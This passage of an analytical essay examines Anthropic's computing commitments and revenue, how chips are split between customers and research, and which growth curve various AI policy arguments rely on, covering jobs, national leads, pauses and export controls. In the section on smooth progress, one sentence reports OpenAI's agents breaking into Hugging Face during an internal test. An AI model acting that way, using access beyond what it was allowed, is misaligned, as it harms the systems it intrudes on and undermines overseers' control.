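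On 2 November Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Most of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest computing deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year.

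Understanding AI gives two possible explanations for the slower growth. Anthropic's revenue may still be growing exponentially, in which case the company can easily pay for what it has ordered. Or demand for Claude Code and its other products may be close to saturation, and the company could then struggle to pay.

Later revenue figures favour the first explanation. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, an estimate of annual revenue from the latest month's sales, was about $81 billion on 31 October. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that it had been about $71 billion a month earlier. That is a rise of 14% in a month, which compounds to 48% a quarter, almost the same pace as in the third quarter. If growth continued at this pace, the run rate would reach about $105 billion by the end of December, slightly more than in Amodei's tenfold scenario. But this projection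 relies on only one month of growth. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13, so a busy month inflates the run rate, and no outsider has verified the figure. The company also warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Investors were willing to take the risk. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and trading opened the next day at $111.50. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, and six technology companies, including Nvidia and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $79.4 billion from the public offering went to Anthropic, and the rest went mainly to existing shareholders who were selling.

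Anthropic could now survive a one-year error. With the new money, it has about $237 billion in cash and short-term investments. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year while the five large deals cost $103 billion and everything else cost about $25 billion, the company would lose $47 billion a year and its money would last about five years. The cost of its smaller deals would shorten that time. If it had ordered $1 trillion of computing power a year, the same money would have lasted about three months.

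### Customers and researchers share the chips

Serving customers takes chips away from research. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a company that pays $100 billion a year for computing power. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train models. Because the company ordered its chips in advance, the split depends on how many customers turn up:

| Revenue | Computing for customers | Computing for research | Profit |
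|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | Loss of $25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

When adoption is slow, an AI company's researchers have more chips at first, but capability suffers later, when the company can't afford its next chip order. Unexpectedly fast adoption leaves researchers fewer chips now, but the revenue pays for more research in a year or two.

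Customer demand has not crowded out research at Anthropic so far. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66%. It estimates that the customer share was down from at most 44% a year earlier.

Anthropic kept this split even though it had customers waiting. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue, so it could probably have earned more that half-year by using some of the researchers' chips to serve the waiting ones. The company doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power, and the waiting customers might have paid less than existing ones. Still, it seems to have valued the next model more than extra sales of the current one.

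A developer could go further and keep its best model for its own research, as Davidson thought possible. Amodei thinks the need for revenue limits this, because a developer that served no customers could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's chips. He also thinks a developer would soon lose its customers if it never trained a new model, so he expects companies to split their computing power, with perhaps half going to research.

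He also expects diminishing returns from training. A company that raises the share of its chips used for research from 50% to 70% has 1.4 times as much computing power for its next model. If each doubling of computing power improves a model by about the same amount, this increase brings only about half the improvement of a doubling.

More money also doesn't have to produce more capable models. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Keeping that promise could be expensive, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power even if it doesn't use it.

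### Three models of investment

In Davidson's growth model, spending on AI grows faster once AI can automate enough work for investors to notice its value. The extra money buys larger training runs and more research on chips and algorithms, leading to AI that can automate more. Because of this feedback, a slower takeoff can reach AGI sooner, as his *Takeoff speeds report* notes.

The model has no deployment lag, so it leaves out the years in which a useful ability earns little. Investors who wait for revenue would increase their spending later than in the model, while those who respond to demonstrations of ability might not. His report also notes that high demand could raise chip prices, depending on how fast factories can expand. The same revenue would then buy less computing power.

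Investment is central to GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI published in 2025. One part of the model calculates how computing power and better algorithms improve AI, another how much work the improved AI can automate, and a third how automation affects the economy. Investment is endogenous, meaning the model calculates it from expected returns instead of taking it as given. Investors in GATE look ahead, so they can pay for chips long before the chips earn anything, but the costs of rapid adjustment stop them from building everything at once.

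GATE is useful for estimating how much investment would make sense if AI were to automate a given share of work, but it is a poor guide to how much companies will invest, because investors don't know what that share will be. Amodei's fear of bankruptcy comes from this uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project uses a simpler rule, in which revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rule predicts about a 14-fold rise in revenue for the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which took thirteen months. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by a similar factor, about 12, between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

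The rule fits less well when OpenAI is included. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025 and had revenue of about $50 billion a year by the autumn of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. On these figures, the two companies' combined revenue grew only six- or sevenfold in a little over a year. Part of Anthropic's growth may have come from gaining market share. The rule also describes only how revenue and capability rise together, so it is not evidence that ten times the revenue would raise capability by another 15 points.

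### If revenue growth halved

Suppose Anthropic's revenue growth halves from 47% to 23.5% a quarter, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2027 would then be $39 billion, instead of $79 billion at the old rate.

The slowdown would not weaken the company's models straight away. Managers might need six months to be sure that it was more than a bad quarter. If they then cut their planned chip order by half, the chips they cut would have arrived 12 to 18 months later, and researchers would have needed about six more months to train and test a model on them. The first weaker model would therefore appear 24 to 30 months after the slowdown began, around the end of 2028 or in the first half of 2029.

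The loss would be modest at first. Amodei says that the industry's computing power roughly triples each year, so it doubles in about seven and a half months. A developer with half the planned computing power would be that far behind in computing power. If computing power accounts for half of all progress and better algorithms for the rest, its models would be about four months behind. But if revenue kept growing at the lower rate, after one year it would be half of what it would have been at the old rate, and after two years a quarter, and the models would fall further behind.

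Some responses would be quicker. Investors could sell shares within minutes, which would make it harder to raise money. Anthropic can also leave one large contract early. Its deal with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Giving up those chips could affect research within months. Most of the other large contracts are much harder to leave. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

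Anthropic could also respond in ways that would hide the slowdown. It could give researchers the chips it had ordered for customers it failed to attract, so its models might even improve faster in 2027. Or it could use its cash reserves to keep ordering chips as planned. A smaller developer without those reserves would have to cut back much sooner.

Slower revenue growth at one developer might not slow frontier capability. If Anthropic's growth halved because its customers moved to OpenAI, OpenAI could buy the chips that Anthropic didn't. Only a slowdown across the whole market would reduce the total computing power available to developers, and even then Google and Meta could fund research with revenue from their other businesses.

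### Whether revenue follows capability

In the short run, capability drives revenue more than the reverse. Customers can switch to a better model within weeks, while revenue takes about two years to lead to one. thezvi blames Anthropic's slower third quarter largely on weak models and expected growth to pick up after the release of Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's 2026 revenue came too late to pay for the models that generated it. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the company ordered much of the computing power it used in early 2026. Its revenue for the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion, too little to pay for orders on that scale. The money came mostly from investors who expected more customers later.

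Revenue probably matters more for the models of 2028. In April 2026, Anthropic made its largest computing commitment up to that point. Its finance chief said the aim was "to keep pace with our unprecedented growth", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. He also said the capacity would help Claude "define the frontier of AI development", so the same order served both customers and research. Investors are more willing to pay for chips when they see customers paying for the results.

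Even so, computing power constrained Anthropic more than revenue did in 2026. The company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments and still could not get enough computing power to meet demand. Another $10 billion of revenue that spring would have bought few additional chips before 2027, except at high short-term prices. AI can also speed up research directly, even if it has no customers.

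Comparing revenue and capability over time can't show which drives the other, because investors' expectations may drive both. Investors who expect a better model fund it in advance, and its revenue comes later. Researchers would learn more from a change in revenue unrelated to model quality. For example, a government might suddenly forbid its agencies to buy from one developer. If that developer's spending on research chips fell behind its rivals' one or two years later, the lost revenue would be a likely cause. If investors made up the difference and spending kept pace, expectations would matter more than revenue.

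To find the effect in the other direction, researchers could compare customers' use before and after a new model's release, while its price and the customers' procedures stayed the same. For both tests, developers would need to publish their spending on training separately from their spending on serving customers and on their own use of AI. Outsiders can only estimate that split from Anthropic's filing.

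## Which curve each strategic argument depends on

People who argue about AI policy often cite evidence about one curve to support a conclusion about another. For example, they may infer job losses from better models, or a lasting national lead from a head start of a few months. One way to test which curve an argument depends on is to suppose that one curve stays flat while the others rise. If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument depends on the flat curve, even if its author cites evidence about a different one.

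This is a test of logic, not a forecast. In reality the curves affect one another. If adoption stayed flat for years, for example, developers would probably run short of money to develop better models.

### A full example: job losses

Chen models how AI could displace workers quickly enough to cause an economic crisis. The table's last column is the product of the two before it. The starting values are invented, and the higher values are the long-run ceilings in the middle of Chen's range.

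| Case | Tasks AI can do | Share of those that firms automate | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Adoption flat, capability rises | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Capability flat, adoption rises | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Both rise | 60% | 80% | 48% |

Doubling capability moves only another 3% of tasks to AI if adoption stays flat. Firms can automate eight times as much as before by catching up with existing models, even if capability doesn't improve. Adoption matters more here because it starts far below its ceiling. If firms had already automated 70% of what AI could do, better models would make more difference.

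Suppose capability doubles inside the developers, but they release no new models. Employers can use only the old models, so they can still automate at most 24% of tasks.

Whether "soon" is right depends even more on adoption. Even if capability jumped to its ceiling tomorrow, firms on Chen's S-curve, with a diffusion speed of 0.5 a year, would need almost four years to go from automating 10% of the tasks AI can do to automating 40%. At half that speed, they would need almost eight.

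Automated tasks are not yet lost jobs, however. In Chen's model, labour's share of income changes as follows:

change in labour's share = new work for people − work that AI takes over − extra automation caused by weak demand

The last term is a feedback loop in which workers who lose income spend less, firms' profits fall, and firms automate more to cut costs. If new work appears as fast as the other two terms remove it, labour's share holds steady even though AI does far more. The argument about jobs therefore depends on adoption and then on impact, because it assumes that firms and customers create too little new work to replace what AI takes over.

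Chen expects displacement to appear first as reduced hiring, which is harder to notice than layoffs, so job advertisements are a better place to look for it than unemployment figures. If advertisements in occupations where firms use AI heavily didn't fall over several years relative to those in similar occupations where firms don't, that would seriously weaken the argument.

### Eight arguments

The table applies the same test to seven more arguments. Formal models exist for some of them. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for RAND, examines when a country's early lead in AI becomes permanent. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause AI development.

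| Argument, and who makes it | What its author cites | Curve it depends on | Premise that often goes unstated | Observation that would undercut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will displace workers soon (Chen, as a stress test) | Fast growth in capability | Adoption, then economic impact | Firms automate quickly and create little new work | Hiring holds up where firms use AI heavily |
| Growth will explode (Davidson, *Takeoff speeds report*) | Capability | Adoption and economic impact | Firms use the AI and can build enough equipment to go with it | AI is in wide use for years and growth stays ordinary |
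| There will be warning signs in time (Christiano) | Gradual progress in capability | Deployment | Outsiders learn about each model before a much stronger one exists | Outsiders learn of large internal gains only long afterwards |
| Safety researchers will have near-final systems to study (Davidson, *Takeoff speeds report*) | Gradual progress in capability | Capability and internal deployment | The last harmless systems resemble the first dangerous ones | Safety methods that work on one model fail on a slightly stronger one |
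| The leading state will keep its lead (Sytsma, under certain conditions) | A lead in capability | Capability, and adoption unless research accelerates itself | Better AI or wider use leads to further improvement faster than rivals catch up | Rivals catch up although the leader uses AI more widely |
| Export controls on chips buy time (Gan) | Computing power | The rival's capability | The rival needs its own research to catch up | The rival keeps pace with few new chips |
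| Development should be paced or paused (Amodei; the AI Futures Project) | Danger from rising capability | Capability on both sides | The rival stops too, or can't catch up in time | A rival could catch up before anyone detected it |
| Institutions have decades to adapt (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Slow adoption | Adoption, or strategic impact for threats from a few users | AI causes problems only once many people use it | A few users do serious damage |

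The growth argument is similar to the one about jobs, but it also requires equipment, because physical inputs limit output in Davidson's growth model no matter how many AI workers there are.

### Smooth progress that outsiders can't see

Christiano expects AI to improve in small steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises his argument that this will give early warning, because developers will deploy each improvement and people will see its effects before the next major advance.

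Even smooth progress in capability may give outsiders no warning if a developer stops releasing new models. Suppose the length of task that a developer's models can complete doubles every four months, and the developer releases nothing for a year. Its staff see three doublings over that year, while everyone else sees an eightfold jump on the day the next model comes out.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale in 2026, when METR counted Anthropic's unreleased models and found a larger acceleration than the company had published. But outsiders also got a warning that year without a release, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The argument therefore depends on outsiders learning what happens inside developers. They learn this most reliably from releases, but they can also learn it from accidents, inspections and voluntary disclosure.

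RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests concrete triggers for governments to reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This is a good measure because governments can act on it without waiting for effects on the economy. But developers hold most of the data, so a government that relied on their voluntary reports could miss the trigger.

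This problem affects Davidson's argument about near-final systems less. He expects safety research to be especially useful when it is done on AI that is similar to the first dangerous systems but not yet dangerous. Flat adoption would not weaken this argument, since a few dozen researchers with access to the model would be enough. Flat release would limit the work to researchers at the developer.

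The speed at which capability rises near the end matters most. In Gan's illustrative scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three, but three quarters of the danger comes in the second half. Researchers would have about three months with the systems most worth studying, which is less time than many experiments take to plan and run. Slowing the second half would therefore help them more than slowing the first.

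### Can a leading state keep its lead?

Sytsma's model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks three gaps between them:

- T, the gap in technology quality, meaning how productive AI is when someone uses it.
- D, the gap in deployment intensity, meaning how widely each economy uses AI in production. This is adoption, and it has nothing to do with release dates.
- H, the gap in hardware available to run AI.

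Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity. The leader also has a temporary head start. Once that has faded, the gaps change as follows:

change in T = λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

change in D = λ₂D + ρT − τ × max(D − H, 0)

change in H = λ₃H + μY

Y is the gap in income, which grows when the leader has better AI or uses it more. A negative λ means a gap tends to close, for example because rivals copy ideas. β measures how much wide use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. The term with τ limits use when there isn't enough hardware. μ measures how much of its extra income the leader spends on more hardware.

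If both blocs always use AI equally widely, the gap in use is zero, the term with β disappears, and the technology gap depends only on λ₁. If λ₁ is −0.14, the technology gap halves about every five years. If λ₁ is positive because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, the technology gap grows even with no gap in use.

Without self-accelerating research, the leader needs both curves. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if:

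β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

For example, suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead grows even though rivals keep copying, because use improves the technology faster than copying spreads it. When hardware is scarce, income can create a similar loop, in which the leader earns more, buys more chips, uses more AI and learns more from it.

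This partly agrees with Ding, who argues that a country's rise depends on how widely it spreads a technology. But in Sytsma's model, adoption isn't necessary if research accelerates itself, and Ding's history of earlier technologies doesn't cover that case.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of them. In another 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, with the share depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the lead was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made the 100-fold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

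These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Of the 100-fold cases, 96% had a positive λ₁, which means that research accelerated itself. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five eighths of all simulations by assumption. No data exist for β and ρ, which Sytsma drew from zero to one. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. The model is mainly useful for identifying the conditions that an advocate of lasting dominance has to establish.

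The cause of a lead also affects what could stop it. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its hardware construction once the leader is five times richer. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without self-accelerating research, but in 6% of cases with it, because the restrictions did little to slow the research driving the lead.

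### Two rivals during a pause

Amodei wants developers to control the pace of frontier AI development. Gan describes a more detailed proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They would pause development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

The usual case for slowing down is that more capable AI is more dangerous. Hold only one country's capability flat, however, and the other overtakes it. The argument therefore depends on two capability curves, and Gan's model gives each country its own. The follower starts six months behind, and it progresses in two ways:

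follower's progress in a month = its own research + 10.6% of the gap to the leader

The second part represents ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original delay, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

If both countries pause research, the gap between them stays the same. Gan writes that agreements "have a clock" because both countries' computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can use more of it. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

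Gan then asks when both countries would keep the agreement. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and cheating that the rival doesn't answer in time 3.2. If the rival does find out in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating therefore stops paying once monitors have about a 32% chance of catching it in time:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

As the time to catch up shrinks, monitors have to work harder to keep that 32% chance, which costs more. Each country will pay at most 1.5, its gain from cooperating rather than racing. At the price Gan assumes, this covers enough monitoring until the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring costs each country more than it gains from cooperating.

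Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for any treaty. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start. At the original price, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it. Two rivals with equal computing power, still six months apart, could not sustain the agreement at all at that price. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so its supporters would need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on the growth of computing power, or some other safeguard.

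The model also assumes that a follower can do something valuable with a temporary secret lead, since otherwise cheating would not be tempting. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the leader's frozen level if no one responded. The leader would still reach the top level first after restarting, because it does research much faster. The evidence on cyberattacks makes the assumption plausible, but a government that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to cheat.

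The benefit of flat capability also depends largely on whether researchers use the extra time for safety. In Gan's scenario, the leader stops alone for 12 months while the follower races on. The chance of a catastrophe is 29% if the leader moves its research chips to safety work and 71% if it gives all its chips to customers, compared with 80% in an unrestricted race. These percentages follow from assumed risks.

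### Chips and copied ideas

Export controls limit a rival's hardware, but the argument that they delay the rival is about its capability, which can also grow through copying. In Gan's example, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for chip controls, adds only 1.3 months to the 12 months it needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9 months.

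If the follower does no research of its own, copying closes half of the gap in about six and a half months but never all of it, because each month removes only a fraction of what is left. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival from overtaking the leader by much more than they delay it from coming close. The delay is long if the danger is a rival pulling ahead, but much shorter if a model slightly behind the frontier is already enough to attack a power grid.

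Gan derived the 81% from an assumed six-month delay and an assumed 12-month catch-up time, rather than measuring it. If rivals copy less than this, chip controls are worth more. A direct test would be to watch a country whose supply of chips had stopped growing. If its models stayed the same number of months behind the leader's for several years, copied ideas or better algorithms would be making up for the missing chips.

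### Decades for some problems and months for others

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions will have decades to adapt because organisations change slowly. Some expert AI forecasters seem to agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to use the machines, was 2116.

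The difference is 69 years, but that number is unstable. The median date for full automation had been 2164 in the previous year's survey, so it became 48 years earlier in a single year. Different wordings of the same question can also shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

The argument that institutions have decades to adapt works for problems caused by adoption. If adoption stays flat, a hospital doesn't have to rewrite its job descriptions, however good AI becomes. But its computers become easier to attack as soon as a few criminals have a better model, even if no doctor there has ever used AI. The hospital may have twenty years to reorganise its wards but only a few months to protect its network. Anyone making the argument should therefore say which problem they mean.

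### Two common errors

One error is to cite slow adoption as evidence that AI lacks an ability. Patel, for example, inferred from firms' low spending on AI that it couldn't do employees' work. But if something else were holding adoption back, spending would stay low no matter how capable the models became. His inference therefore depends on his claim that a capable AI would be easier to take on than a new employee.

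Low adoption can be a misleading measure of what models can do. Few people used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until GPT-5 began to choose them automatically, by which time the ability had existed for almost a year.

The opposite error is to cite benchmark gains as evidence for a claim about jobs. MMLU tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the 90% that human experts achieve. Yet researchers who tracked workers in Denmark found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. A year is a short time, so larger effects could still have followed, but nobody could have predicted when from the scores alone. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar error in his 2016 advice about radiologists.

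The same RAND study recommends basing different policies on different evidence. Safety and security measures should follow changes in capability, while help for workers can follow observed effects on the labour market. This is sensible as long as governments can see those effects early. If Chen is right that displacement begins with jobs that employers never advertise, a ministry that waits for unemployment to rise will act late, even though it is right to base help for workers on labour-market effects.
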